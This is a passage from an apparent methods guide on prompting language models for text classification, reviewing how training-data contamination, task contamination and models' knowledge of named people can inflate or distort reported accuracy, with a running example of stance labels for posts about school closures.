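| About 500, plus validation | Depends on conventions | Up to about 40 | LoRA for accuracy, or optimised questions if no graphics processor is available |
| 10,000 or more | Any | Any | A trained classifier, with Naive Bayes as a fast baseline |

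The type of label is the hardest part to judge in advance. Šuppa and Kopčan could not tell from a task's description whether its labels were plain, and Jev did well on some tasks with long annotation guidelines. A prompt costs little, so it makes sense to try one before deciding.

For the school-closure posts, the researcher could start with a prompt that states the rule for neutral posts, then compare the model's answers with gold labels for a few hundred posts, one class at a time. If most of the errors involve "neutral", a clearer rule may fix them. If the errors persist after one or two revisions, the researcher can use the same labels to help train a classifier, but will need new ones for the final test.

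## How a model may already know the answers

A language model may do well on an old public benchmark, such as the Amazon reviews, because of something specific in its training text. Which claims about the result still hold depends on what that text contained.

### Four kinds of exposure

Suppose the researcher publishes the posts about closing schools with their gold labels, and another team later reports that a new model classified the test posts accurately from a prompt. That team might claim that its method works on unseen texts, needs no labels for this task, or measures what the posts say.

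The model's training text might include the test posts without their labels, for instance because a crawler copied them from the social network. Through this input-only exposure, the model could have learned the debate's slang and which arguments tend to occur together, but it could not have memorised the annotators' decisions.

If the crawler also copied the researcher's data file, the training text contains the posts together with their gold labels, which is test-item contamination. The model may be repeating labels from memory, so a good score would not show that it can classify new posts or that it could have classified these posts without having seen their labels.

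Task contamination, a term from Li and Flanigan, means that the model's training text includes labelled examples of the same task but not the test posts. These examples might come from the dataset's own training portion or from another team's study of school closures. The score may still be a fair guide to the model's performance on new posts, but other people's labels helped to produce it.

A model can also base a label on what it already knows about the subject, even if it has never seen the dataset. Suppose a post says only "Speaking at the school board tonight at 7", and its author is a well-known campaigner against closures. A model that recognises the name may answer "against". That is probably the author's view, but the post takes no position, so it is neutral under the researcher's definition.

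| Kind of exposure | What the training text included | Claim it damages |
|---|---|---|
| Input-only exposure | The test posts | "Works on unseen texts" |
| Test-item contamination | The test posts with their gold labels | "Works on unseen texts" and "needs no labels for this task" |
| Task contamination | Other labelled examples of the task | "Needs no labels for this task" |
| Knowledge of the subject | Facts about the people or events in the posts | "Measures what the text says" |

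How much input-only exposure matters depends on which posts the researcher wants to label next. If they come from the same months of the epidemic, the model was probably trained on many of them too, and a score raised by this exposure may predict its accuracy on them quite well. The same score could overstate its accuracy on posts about a policy announced after the training cutoff.

### Routes into the training text

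Dataset repositories are the most direct way for labelled data to enter a model's training data. Libraries such as Hugging Face's make labelled data easy to download, and a typical record has the text and its gold label side by side.

Bug reports can quote a few items from a dataset, and some of the labelled MultiWOZ turns that King and Flanigan found were in such reports. Papers about a dataset usually print examples too. *Can we trust the evaluation on ChatGPT?* (Aiyappa, An and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a tweet from a stance test set with its target, but without the gold label. Bug reports and papers probably contain far fewer items than a copied data file.

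A web page can also contain a task without quoting any dataset. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021) point to websites that list trivia questions with their answers, which are in effect labelled data for question answering. They suspect that such pages explain much of what language models can do without examples. Reviews with star ratings would likewise provide labels for sentiment, and a debate site that sorts comments under "for" and "against" would provide them for stance.

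Evaluators can themselves expose test items by sending them to a hosted model whose owner trains on users' conversations. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) examined 212 papers from ChatGPT's first year that had tested OpenAI's models. In 90 of them, the researchers had used the web interface, whose terms allowed OpenAI to train on what users typed. These researchers sent about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets, and for more than half of the datasets they sent over 95% of the portion they were using. They sent nearly all of the test sets of MultiWOZ 2.4 and SemEval-2016 Task 6, a well-known collection of stance tweets.

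These figures cover data that OpenAI could have used for training, but outsiders can't tell whether it did. Data sent through the programming interface has been exempt from training since March 2023, so the simplest precaution is to check the provider's current terms and choose a form of access that rules out training on the data.

Most of these queries contained no gold labels, so they count as input-only exposure. But some evaluators included labels, either as examples in the prompt or as reference answers for the model to use in grading. Even a query without a label includes an instruction that explains the task. Balloccu and colleagues cite an experiment by Shi and Lipani in which training on texts with instructions improved a model's performance even though it never saw the gold labels.

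### How FLAN and T0 held tasks out

Instruction tuning deliberately trains a model on labelled data. Developers rewrite each example from many labelled datasets as an instruction with its answer, and continue training a pretrained model on the result. Two early projects, FLAN and T0, left whole families of tasks out of the collection to test whether instruction tuning also helps with tasks that aren't in it.

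In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) built FLAN from 62 datasets, sorted into 12 clusters such as sentiment, translation and entailment. To test FLAN on entailment, they trained a version on the other clusters. They also removed the paraphrase datasets from that version, because judging whether two sentences mean the same thing is close to judging whether one implies the other. They counted a task as unseen only if its whole cluster was absent from training, whereas some earlier work required only that the particular dataset be absent.

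FLAN did well on sentiment under this rule. Without any sentiment datasets in its instruction tuning, it classified IMDB film reviews with 94.1% accuracy, compared with 76.9% for the same model before tuning and 95.5% for a trained classifier. On Sent140, a set of tweets, it reached 69.9%, far above the untuned model's 41.4% but well below a trained classifier's 87.0%. Tuning on other tasks evidently helped, but the pretraining text came from the web, and the developers did not remove reviews with ratings from it. These results therefore don't show that FLAN can classify sentiment without having seen labelled examples.

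To check whether the pretraining text contained test items, a program searched it for any run of about 13 words from each test example. The examples without a match formed a "clean" subset. A lower score on that subset than on the full test set would suggest that overlap had inflated the full score.

Only 61 of the 9,536 examples in DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset, had no overlap with the training data. However, 99.6% of the overlapping passages were in the background text that accompanies each question, and no example had a match in both its question and its answer. The model had trained on the articles but not on the exercises based on them. In two parts of ANLI, an entailment dataset, over 97% of the overlaps were also in the background passage rather than in the sentence to be judged.

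Across the datasets checked, scores on clean subsets were not systematically lower. Apart from the datasets with almost no clean examples, scores fell by more than 1% only on ReCoRD and PIQA. In both, the task is to choose the best continuation of a text, so having seen the complete text could help directly. Wei and colleagues caution that matching runs of words produces false positives, and that the clean examples may differ from the rest in difficulty. The check also covered only datasets that OpenAI had used to test GPT-3, and none of them were for sentiment or stance.

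For T0, Webson and colleagues held out tasks on entailment, sentence completion, word meaning and pronoun reference. They searched the pretraining text for long exact matches with the test items. In the first part of ANLI, 337 of 1,000 premises matched, but only 6 of 1,000 hypotheses, the sentences the model has to judge. In RTE, another entailment dataset, 5.2% of the hypotheses matched. Most of these were short facts like "Paris is the capital of France", which may help a model that relies on its knowledge instead of the premise. The worst case was HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, where 9% of the items matched and the right ending was on the same web page as the beginning.

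T0 also shows how task contamination can arise without any overlap in test items. The main version, which had no sentence-completion data in its instruction tuning, had a median accuracy of 33.7% on HellaSwag over several prompts, where guessing gives 25%. Another version, T0+, was also tuned on HellaSwag's training portion and other datasets, and it scored 85.8%. Because T0+ answered from an instruction with no examples in the prompt, someone who didn't know what was in its tuning data might have called its result zero-shot too.

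T0's tuning data includes AG News, DBPedia and IMDB, so although T0 is a zero-shot system for entailment, it is a trained classifier for news topics. An AG News score from a model tuned on this collection can't be evidence that classification works without labels.

### What recent instruction data contains

Developers of general-purpose models have little reason to leave useful tasks out of the training data. They mostly check for copies of test items, and mainly for the benchmarks they plan to report.

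*From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) describes an audit of a tuning mixture with 6,072,160 examples from 309 source tasks. The mixture draws on the Flan Collection, a later and larger set of instruction data that leaves out the benchmarks MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. The collection includes AQuA and StrategyQA, which train the kind of multi-step reasoning that BIG-Bench Hard tests. The paper treats training on related tasks as normal in general-purpose tuning and distinct from having seen the test questions. The mixture also draws on Tülu 3, whose developers dropped a training dataset if it overlapped with more than 2% of their own evaluation suite. The paper says this meaningfully reduces the risk of contamination but doesn't prove that none remains.

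The instruction data for the open model Olmo 3 comprises about 2 million prompts with answers, 260,000 pairs of preferred and rejected replies, and 169,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, according to *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026). The developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), says they searched for every part of every benchmark in their evaluation software and removed the matches. They concentrated on a late stage of pretraining because earlier research suggested that models memorise most near the end. The first version of their tool missed SQuAD v2 because of a processing error. Such a filter would not remove a stance dataset that isn't among their benchmarks.

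Tuning data can overlap with benchmarks that the developers had not considered. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) compared several tuning datasets with tests of computer-security knowledge and found modest overlap between one test, CyberMetric-500, and both Tülu 3 and Alpaca. Most matches across the datasets were similar in meaning rather than wording, so a search for identical runs of words would have missed many of them.

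A developer's statement that the training data has been "decontaminated" is therefore only weakly reassuring for the school-closure task. It usually means that someone removed copies of certain well-known tests. The training data could still include labelled stance data from other sources, as well as the researcher's own dataset if it is public.

### The case of ChatGPT and the SemEval tweets

Aiyappa and colleagues used the SemEval stance tweets to look for the effect of evaluators' queries. In December 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release, Zhang, Ding and Jing posted a paper reporting their use of it to classify tweets from two stance datasets, SemEval-2016 Task 6 and P-Stance. OpenAI then updated the model several times. If OpenAI had trained it on the submitted tweets, later versions might do better on them.

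Aiyappa and colleagues repeated the test with the same prompt. They entered 860 SemEval tweets by hand into the 30 January 2023 version and ran both datasets on the 13 February version. The table gives micro-F1, which pools the correct and incorrect answers for the "favor" and "against" classes before computing a single F1.

| Dataset and target | First version | 30 January | 13 February |
|---|---|---|---|
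| SemEval, Hillary Clinton | 79.5 | 87.8 | 82.9 |
| SemEval, feminist movement | 68.4 | 83.2 | 75.9 |
| SemEval, legalising abortion | 58.2 | 72.4 | 65.6 |
| P-Stance, Donald Trump | 82.8 | – | 83.8 |
| P-Stance, Joe Biden | 82.3 | – | 83.1 |
| P-Stance, Bernie Sanders | 79.4 | – | 79.7 |

On SemEval, the average rose by 12.5 points by the end of January, then fell by about half that much. On P-Stance, it rose by only 0.7 points.

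P-Stance is a poor control group because Zhang, Ding and Jing had submitted its tweets as well. If their queries caused the rise on SemEval, they should have affected P-Stance somewhat too. P-Stance also has no January score. Between the first version and the February one, the score rose by 6.1 points on SemEval and 0.7 on P-Stance. On macro-F1 for the same two classes, the gains shrink to 1.9 and 0.3.

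The way the answers were collected may explain part of the pattern. In January, many tweets went into the same chat session, so the model's input could include earlier tweets and its answers to them. In February, each tweet got a new session. The baseline is also uncertain, because Zhang, Ding and Jing reported two kinds of F1 with seemingly identical definitions, and Aiyappa and colleagues had to guess which was which. Even with the two columns swapped, the January gain is about 10 points or more on either measure.

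The results could reflect leakage or a model that got better at the task, and Aiyappa and colleagues say they can't tell which from their data. More generally, they argue that nobody outside OpenAI could have ruled leakage out. The SemEval labels had been public since 2016, so even the first version may have learned from them.

The kind of exposure is also unclear. Zhang, Ding and Jing's prompts contained tweets and targets but no gold labels, so training on them would have been input-only exposure. But OpenAI hired people to rank the model's answers to some users' prompts. If a rater had preferred "against" to "favor" for one of these tweets, that preference would have acted as a label, though perhaps not the one SemEval gave.

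### Knowledge of the subject when the text is silent

A model can give an unsupported label without having seen any of the dataset. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, tested this with 995 public figures whose Wikipedia pages were the most read over the previous year. They gave each figure up to four control names: one with the same first name, one with the same surname, one that differed by one edit, and an invented one for the same region and gender.

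They then put each name into the same short texts about an ordinary person. Some texts contradicted the facts about the famous namesake, for example by describing a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg. Others gave no such details, only that the person had joined a community choir. They asked three commercial models to label the person's occupation, age bracket, country and gender from the text alone, with "cannot determine" as an option. Because only the name changed, any difference in the labels between a famous name and its controls had to come from what the model associated with that name.

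All three models recognised at least 93% of the figures, but none ever gave the remembered label when the text contradicted the facts. For example, they classified a plumber with a film star's name as a plumber.

When the text gave no indication of a person's occupation, age or country, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always answered "cannot determine". GPT-5.6 Luna assigned the famous person's occupation in 17.0% of cases, age bracket in 14.9% and country in 6.8%, but never did so when the name was invented. For example, when a text said that Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a vegetable garden, it chose "entertainment" as her occupation.

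Names that shared only a first name or surname with the famous person had no effect, and names that differed by one edit had an effect in only about 1% of cases. The rate was higher for people who had received public attention all year (30.7 points for occupation) than for those who had received it for a single month (7.3 points).

Ordinary quality checks would miss these errors. Of the 359 labels that GPT-5.6 Luna gave without evidence, 98.6% were true of the famous person, so comparing them with an encyclopedia would have confirmed nearly all of them. Human annotators who recognise the name may make the same mistake, and then the model's answer would match the gold label.

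The wording of the instruction affected the rate considerably. Telling the model that low-accuracy annotators would be removed from the project raised the rate for occupation from 17.0 to 25.7 points. Offering a bonus for every specific answer raised it to 29.3. A researcher who wants careful labels should therefore ask for what the text supports and avoid penalising "cannot determine" or "neutral".

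Wang and Song tried two remedies. One was a sentence warning that the person might share a name with a public figure but was not that figure. The other, name masking, replaced every name with "[PERSON]". Each reduced the unsupported labels for occupation, age and country to zero, and accuracy stayed at 99% or more when the text did state these facts.

On texts whose pronouns made the gender clear, the warning lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy at classifying gender from 85.9% to 77.7%, while masking names raised it to 100%. But masking depends on software that finds every name, removes any legitimate information the names convey, and is useless if the task is about who the person is.

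For stance, the last two drawbacks could be serious. If a post says "I'm with the governor on this" and names her, masking removes the only clue to the writer's position. Whoever writes the codebook has to decide whether that clue should count, since the label then depends on knowing the governor's policy. It may be enough to hide only the name of the post's author. Another option is to classify each post with and without masking, which doubles the number of requests, and read the posts where the answers differ. With GPT-5.6 Luna, this comparison flagged 12.5% of texts, and using the masked answer whenever the two disagreed raised overall accuracy from 96.5% to 99.9%.

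These experiments used short artificial texts and very famous people, and none involved stance. Most posts about school closures come from people about whom models have learned nothing. The risk is greatest for posts by or about politicians, union leaders and well-known doctors, who may also be the people researchers most want to study.

### Semantic contamination in fake-news detection

Deciding whether a news claim is true requires some knowledge of the world, so it is hard to say when a model's training data has given it too much. A model trained on news about an election should be able to reject a false report of the result. But if its training data also included a fact-checker's verdict on that report, it only needs to reproduce the verdict.

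Chen, Huang and Dhingra (2024), in *Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback*, found signs of this in 3,212 claims from the fact-checking site Snopes. GPT-4o was nearly perfect on older claims and did worse on those from around and after its training cutoff. Giving it search results largely restored its performance. But on 9,244 claims from another site, PolitiFact, the models did better on newer claims, even past their cutoffs, apparently because recent false claims there are more sensational and easier to spot. RoBERTa, a much smaller model with far less knowledge of the world, showed the same trend after training on the task. Good results on new claims can therefore come from superficial patterns rather than knowledge or reasoning.

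Xu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *SSA*, call the influence of related knowledge semantic contamination and distinguish two forms. Entity contamination concerns what a model has learned about a person or organisation, and fact contamination concerns a particular event. They define entity contamination by the condition

|P(y | x, K(e)) − P(y | x, ¬K(e))| > τ,

where x is the news item, y the label, K(e) the model's knowledge about entity e, and τ a threshold. In words, there is contamination if the model would give the label a clearly different probability without that knowledge.

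Nobody can observe the second probability directly, because it belongs to a model that doesn't exist. Xu and colleagues approximate it by swapping names. For example, they replace "Trump" with "Wannetta" and add a note that Wannetta is an American politician. On LIAR2, a set of about 23,000 fact-checked statements with six possible labels, the swap lowered the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 from 29.2% to 23.4%.

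But the swap can also change the right answer, which may partly explain the lower accuracy. A claim about what Trump wrote in a book, for example, no longer has a right answer if an invented politician replaces him. Xu and colleagues concede they can't guarantee that the swap preserves the meaning.

They also deliberately exposed models to LIAR2 by further training them on different kinds of text. The table shows the same Qwen model's accuracy on the original statements.

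| Added training text | Closest kind of exposure | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.2% |
| Text on the same topics or from the same source | Knowledge of the subject | 32.9% |
| Information about the dataset, such as how common each label is | – | 33.5% |
| The dataset's statements without labels | Input-only exposure | 34.5% |
| The statements with their labels | Test-item contamination | 51.3% |

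Related text alone added nearly 4 points, although it contained none of the labelled statements. The model in the first row can't be assumed to be free of such text, because Qwen's original training data is not public. *DCR* (2025) found signs that a smaller Qwen2.5 model's training data included related statements or descriptions of the task before anyone deliberately added them. That model still scored only 24.4%, so such exposure doesn't guarantee a good result.

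### Two readings of "unsupervised"

Zhang, Ding and Jing called their ChatGPT results zero-shot because they had not trained the model on any labelled tweets. Aiyappa and colleagues objected that stance detection on these datasets "may no longer be a zero-shot problem for ChatGPT". People disagree about the word "unsupervised" in the same way, and both sides can be right because they mean different things by it.

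On the strict reading, a result is unsupervised only if the model never trained on labelled examples of the task, in pretraining or afterwards. This reading is the right one for claims about what a model can learn from ordinary text. It also matters when a research team invents a new set of categories. The model cannot have trained on labels for them, so only results obtained without training on a task's labels show the team what to expect.

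The strict reading is hard to satisfy and even harder to verify. It requires searching the training text, which is impossible for most hosted models, and deciding what counts as the same task, which researchers disagree about. Wei and colleagues removed paraphrase datasets before testing entailment, but Webson and colleagues kept them, arguing that paraphrase requires each sentence to imply the other, while entailment goes in only one direction. For stance on school closures, one would have to decide whether labelled tweets about face masks or abortion count as the same task. If entailment is close enough to stance, a model trained on entailment also fails to meet the strict reading.

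In the practical sense, a result is unsupervised if the project needed no new labels. This is the right definition for someone deciding whether to pay annotators. If a model learned to recognise stance from 10,000 tweets that another team labelled, the researcher benefits from that work just by writing a prompt. Task contamination is then no more objectionable than downloading a trained classifier.

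Even on the practical reading, test-item contamination can still mislead. A published score of 80 on tweets the model has memorised is a poor guide to how well it will classify 5,000 posts it has never seen. A model that learns from existing labels also picks up their annotation conventions. If the original team counted shared headlines as support, the model may keep doing so even if the new codebook calls them neutral.

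Neither reading covers what the model already knows about the subject. A model could satisfy the strict reading and still label a campaigner's announcement "against" because it recognises the campaigner's name.

Anyone writing up such a result can avoid the dispute by replacing the word with two facts: how many labels the project used, including those used to choose the prompt, and what is known about labelled examples of the task in the model's training data. For most hosted models, the writer will have to report that the developer has not disclosed whether the training data included such examples.

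## How far exposure raises the score

Suppose a crawler copied part of the researcher's data file, so that a model trained on a share c of the test posts together with their gold labels. Its accuracy on the whole test set is then a weighted average:

observed accuracy = (1 − c) × accuracy on unseen posts + c × accuracy on seen posts.

If the model saw 30% of the posts and gets 98% of those right, but only 80% of the others, its observed accuracy is 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.854. A trained classifier with an accuracy of 0.83 would score lower than the model, although it does better on new posts. The inflation equals the share of posts seen times the gap between the two accuracies, here 0.3 × 0.18, or 5.4 points. Exposure to just over a sixth of the posts would be enough to put the model ahead.

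Researchers seldom know either c or the accuracy on seen posts. For example, nobody knows either number for the Amazon reviews on which prompted models beat Naive Bayes. Finding c requires searching the training text, which is impossible for most hosted models and can miss labelled items even when the text is public. Measuring accuracy on seen posts requires a list of the posts the model saw. Even with that list, the seen posts may be easier than the others, in which case exposure explains only part of the gap in accuracy.

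Accuracy can be well below 100% even on items the model has seen. In the LIAR2 experiment, training Qwen2.5 on the statements with their labels raised its accuracy only from 29% to 51%, and *DCR* concludes that the task remains hard even for models that have seen the test data. With a gain of that size, exposure to 30% of the statements would still add over 6 points to the overall score.

The formula describes test-item contamination, but with task contamination, labelled examples from another dataset can raise accuracy on every post, including those the model has never seen.

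### Scores before and after the training cutoff

If task contamination matters, models should do better on datasets that were public before their training cutoff than on later ones. Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Task Contamination*, tested this with 12 models and 16 classification datasets. Five of the models were versions of GPT-3, from the original davinci to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The other seven had open weights, including GPT-J, LLaMA, and two instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna. The dataset came out before the model's cutoff in 136 of the 192 model-dataset pairs and after it in the other 56.

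Models beat the majority baseline significantly more often on the earlier datasets, both zero-shot and few-shot. The table gives some zero-shot accuracies for the GPT-3 series, in percent. The first three datasets came out before the cutoffs of all five models, and the last three came out after.

| Dataset | Majority baseline | davinci | davinci-001 | davinci-002 | davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
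| RTE (entailment, 2009) | 52.7 | 29.6 | 57.4 | 75.1 | 83.8 | 72.6 |
| SST-2 (film reviews, 2013) | 50.9 | 0.3 | 58.0 | 85.1 | 73.4 | 81.8 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions, 2019) | 62.2 | 19.6 | 78.7 | 83.5 | 85.0 | 87.1 |
| NLI4Wills (legal wills, 2022) | 55.7 | 17.6 | 23.1 | 15.7 | 33.7 | 41.6 |
| CREPE (false presuppositions, 2023) | 72.8 | 20.5 | 40.1 | 28.1 | 42.1 | 69.3 |
| FOMC (central-bank statements, 2023) | 49.4 | 33.3 | 52.6 | 61.5 | 54.0 | 59.5 |

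FOMC is the exception among the later datasets. Its creators tried it on GPT-3 models before publishing it, and Li and Flanigan suspect that OpenAI trained on the data they submitted. A release date after the cutoff therefore doesn't guarantee that a model hasn't seen the data.

In their second analysis, they searched the data used to tune Alpaca and Vicuna for labelled examples, by looking for telltale words such as "entailment" and reading the matches. They also compared each model's accuracy with LLaMA's, averaged over zero-shot and few-shot prompts. Some of the results are below.

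| Model | Dataset | Labelled examples found | Change from LLaMA (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | RTE | 33 | +10.6 |
| Vicuna | QNLI | 28 | +10.0 |
| Alpaca | SST-2 | 8 | +14.6 |
| Alpaca | NewsMet | 4 | +7.2 |
| Alpaca | CREPE | 0 | +24.2 |
| Vicuna | StrategyQA | 0 | +10.3 |
| Alpaca | NLI4Wills | 0 | −13.5 |
| Vicuna | CB | 0 | −23.2 |

The largest gain and the largest loss both occurred where the search had found no examples, so a 10-point gain in any single case is weak evidence of contamination. The overall pattern supports Li and Flanigan more, because accuracy rose in all 5 cases where they found more than one example but in only 4 of the 18 where they found none. However, 3 of those 5 cases are Vicuna on entailment tasks, so they are hardly independent.

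The third analysis, task example extraction, prompted each model to write training examples for a task. Any valid example counted, whether or not it matched one in the dataset. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced examples for 13 of the 16 datasets, and davinci-001 for three. The method can miss contamination. Alpaca produced no examples for SST-2, although its tuning data contained eight.

The fourth used Spider, a task of turning questions into database queries. The prompt left out the names of the tables and columns, so a model that reproduced a query exactly had probably seen it in training. Models with more exact matches were also more accurate when given the names, with a correlation of 0.88. Li and Flanigan take this as strong evidence of contamination, but say they can't determine how much of the accuracy it explains. A better model might also be better at guessing obvious table names.

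Their most striking result combines the dates with the extraction test. In 5 of the 56 later pairs, the model could produce examples of the task. In the remaining 51, the model beat the majority baseline significantly only once: davinci-001 scored 50.4% against a baseline of 39.7% on NewsMTSC-RW, a set of sentences from political news labelled for sentiment. They conclude that models rarely beat the baseline on uncontaminated classification tasks. If that were true in general, zero-shot classification would mostly reuse other people's labels.

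### Problems with the 51 pairs

Of these 51 pairs, 28 come from the four models with the earliest cutoffs (Fairseq MoE, GPT-J, davinci and davinci-001). More datasets come after an early cutoff, but models with early cutoffs also tend to be weaker. The open models scored close to the baseline on average even on datasets from before 2021, so their failures on later ones can be explained without contamination. The two strongest models, davinci-003 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, account for only four pairs, all on NLI4Wills or CREPE.

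Many of the zero-shot scores are also too low to measure understanding. The original davinci got 0.3% on SST-2, where guessing gives about 50%, and 91.7% once the prompt included a few examples. It could evidently tell positive reviews from negative ones but, without examples, didn't answer with the permitted labels. Similarly, LLaMA scored about 2% zero-shot on the two NewsMTSC datasets and over 40% with examples.

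Some of the test sets are small. StrategyQA's has 229 questions, so a model has to beat the baseline by about 8 points to pass a significance test at the 99% level, and a modest but useful advantage would usually fail it.

Li and Flanigan acknowledge that extraction is inconclusive for models without instruction tuning, because these models can't follow the request for examples. Such models account for 31 of the 51 pairs. The test may also wrongly flag more capable models, since a model that understands entailment can write an example without having seen a labelled one. Excluding pairs with extracted examples may therefore exclude the models that are good at the task. Three of the five excluded pairs are on FOMC, where the models beat the baseline by 12 to 14 points with the better of their two prompts.

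Li and Flanigan anticipated two other objections, one of which is that newer datasets may be harder. They removed tasks known to be difficult for language models and checked the rest with trained classifiers, whose accuracy did not correlate with the year of release (R² = 0.001). This is a good control for general difficulty, but not for annotation conventions. A trained classifier learns these conventions from its examples, so its accuracy could stay level even if newer datasets became harder to label from a prompt.

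The other objection is that later GPT-3 models improved because of instruction tuning rather than contamination. They reply that from davinci-001 to davinci-002, performance rose on datasets from before 2021 and fell on later ones, which a general improvement would not explain. Their zero-shot scores, which fell on five of the seven later datasets, support this. With examples in the prompt, however, davinci-002 did better than davinci-001 on five of those seven, so some of the zero-shot falls may come from another problem with the form of the answer.

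The evidence for some task contamination is still fairly good, because the difference between earlier and later datasets is large and three other methods also suggest contamination. The evidence that models can do little without it is much weaker.

### Newer models and newer data

"Rarely above the baseline" doesn't hold as a general rule for recent models. Qwen2.5-7B, a model from 2024, labelled 93% of the PolicyBench tickets correctly. The tickets date from 2026, and guessing would get 50% right. GPT-5.6 Luna labelled 96.5% of Wang and Song's short texts correctly. Both sets are artificial and fairly easy, but GPT-5 and GPT-4o also did well on the South Slavic test sets, most of which are not public.

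These results show that the models can classify texts whose labels they can't have memorised, but the results don't rule out task contamination. The models have probably trained on many labelled examples of sentiment, topic and entailment, so researchers can no longer test how well they would do on such tasks without having seen any.

*CoreEval* (2025) offers some direct evidence on stance by comparing many models' zero-shot performance on existing datasets and on versions updated with newer real-world knowledge. On the updated versions, proprietary models scored 5.4 points lower on average and open models 3.6 points lower, with substantial drops on stance and emotion. The paper suggests contamination as one reason, though the updated texts may also be harder to label or fit their old labels less well. A loss of 4 or 5 points would reduce a model to the majority baseline only if its original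 score was already close to it.

Comparisons by date also need to control for difficulty. In *FIRE-Bench* (2026), AI agents try to rediscover published research findings, a very different task from classification. On easy tasks, an agent based on o4-mini scored 64.6 for findings from before the model's cutoff and 42.1 for later ones, but on hard tasks it scored 12.2 and 20.1 respectively. Across all 40 tasks, scores were not consistently higher for the earlier findings at the same level of difficulty.

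### Practice on the form of the task

A model can also score higher after practising a type of question, without seeing the test items or learning more about their subject. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. It includes adding instructions and answers to the pretraining text, or choosing that text by how much it improves benchmark scores. They think it makes comparisons between models misleading, though they don't regard it as cheating.

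They tested 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and GSM8K (school maths). To separate practice from sheer scale, they fitted the equation

A = α × max(0, log C − c₀) + θN + r,

where A is accuracy, C the computation used in pretraining, c₀ the point at which accuracy starts to exceed the chance level r, and α the rate at which it then grows. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for earlier ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at the same scale. It came to 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

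Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained every model further on the same set of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before testing it on MMLU, and on about 600,000 maths problems before GSM8K. The newer models' advantage shrank to half a point on each test and was no longer significant. The older models had improved much more, apparently because they had less earlier training on similar material. Giving this extra training only to older models created a gap of 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, similar to the newer models' original advantage.

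This doesn't yet distinguish practice from memorised test items, so the researchers varied how they got an answer from the model. In one version, a program scored the text of each possible answer, much like scoring label words. In the other, the prompt listed the answers and the model picked one. The table shows how far newer models were ahead of older ones at the same scale.

| Benchmark | Scoring the text of each answer | Picking from a list |
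|---|---|---|
| MMLU | No significant difference | 7 points |
| ARC (school science) | No significant difference | 12 points |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | No significant difference | 11 points |

The newer models were better only at picking from a list. Practice with this format is a likelier explanation than memorised answers, which should have given them some advantage with either method.

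The same thing could happen when a researcher compares two models on the school-closure posts. If one model does better when the prompt lists "for", "against" and "neutral" but not when a program scores the three words, it may only have had more practice with lists of options. That practice is useful to someone who just needs labels, but it could undermine a claim that the model understands stance better.

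Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose training every model on the same task data before comparing them. This requires access to both the data and the models' weights. If the data consists of labelled stance examples, the comparison no longer tests zero-shot prompting, because the models have become trained classifiers.

### What determines the size of the effect

Researchers measure the effect of exposure directly by deliberately putting test items into a model's training text. They choose at random which items to insert and how many copies, so any sizeable gap in score between inserted and held-out items must come from exposure. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) is based on the idea that the same kind of insertion can also help correct a contaminated score.

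Repeating test questions in the training text has a large effect on the score. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch on web text mixed with questions and correct answers from seven multiple-choice benchmarks. The table gives accuracy in percent by the number of copies of each question in the training text.

| Parameters | No copies | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
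|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 89.2 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 95.4 |

With these figures, the largest model's score would rise by 4.7 points (0.3 × 15.5) by the formula if 30% of the test items had four copies each in the training text. With 144 copies each, the score would rise by 13 points.

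The table also suggests that larger models gain more from a few copies, but the comparison is imperfect because the larger models were trained on more text, in proportion to their size. When Bordt and colleagues held the amount of text constant at 7 billion tokens, the difference was clearer, with four copies adding 5 points for the smallest model and 20 for the largest.

More copies of the labelled data in the training text don't always raise the score. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, found that a small GPT-2 model's scores rose at first, began to fall at around 10 copies, and by 20 were sometimes lower than with none. They note that this pattern may not hold for all datasets and training texts.

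A model needs more repetition to learn long answers than short ones. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) added between 1 and 3,162 copies of a set of competition maths problems, with full solutions, to the training data of models with up to 344 million parameters. The models gained almost nothing from 10 copies and were close to perfect from about 100. To benefit, a model had to reproduce a solution that could run to hundreds of tokens, and one wrong token could ruin it. A class label is only a word or two, so a model should need fewer copies to learn it.

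All of this holds only if the model doesn't forget. In another experiment, Bordt and colleagues inserted the questions during one stretch of training and then continued training on new text. The advantage shrank steadily, and after enough new text it disappeared even for questions with 144 copies. When they repeated the same 100 million tokens, some of the advantage remained, so forgetting seems to depend on the text being new.

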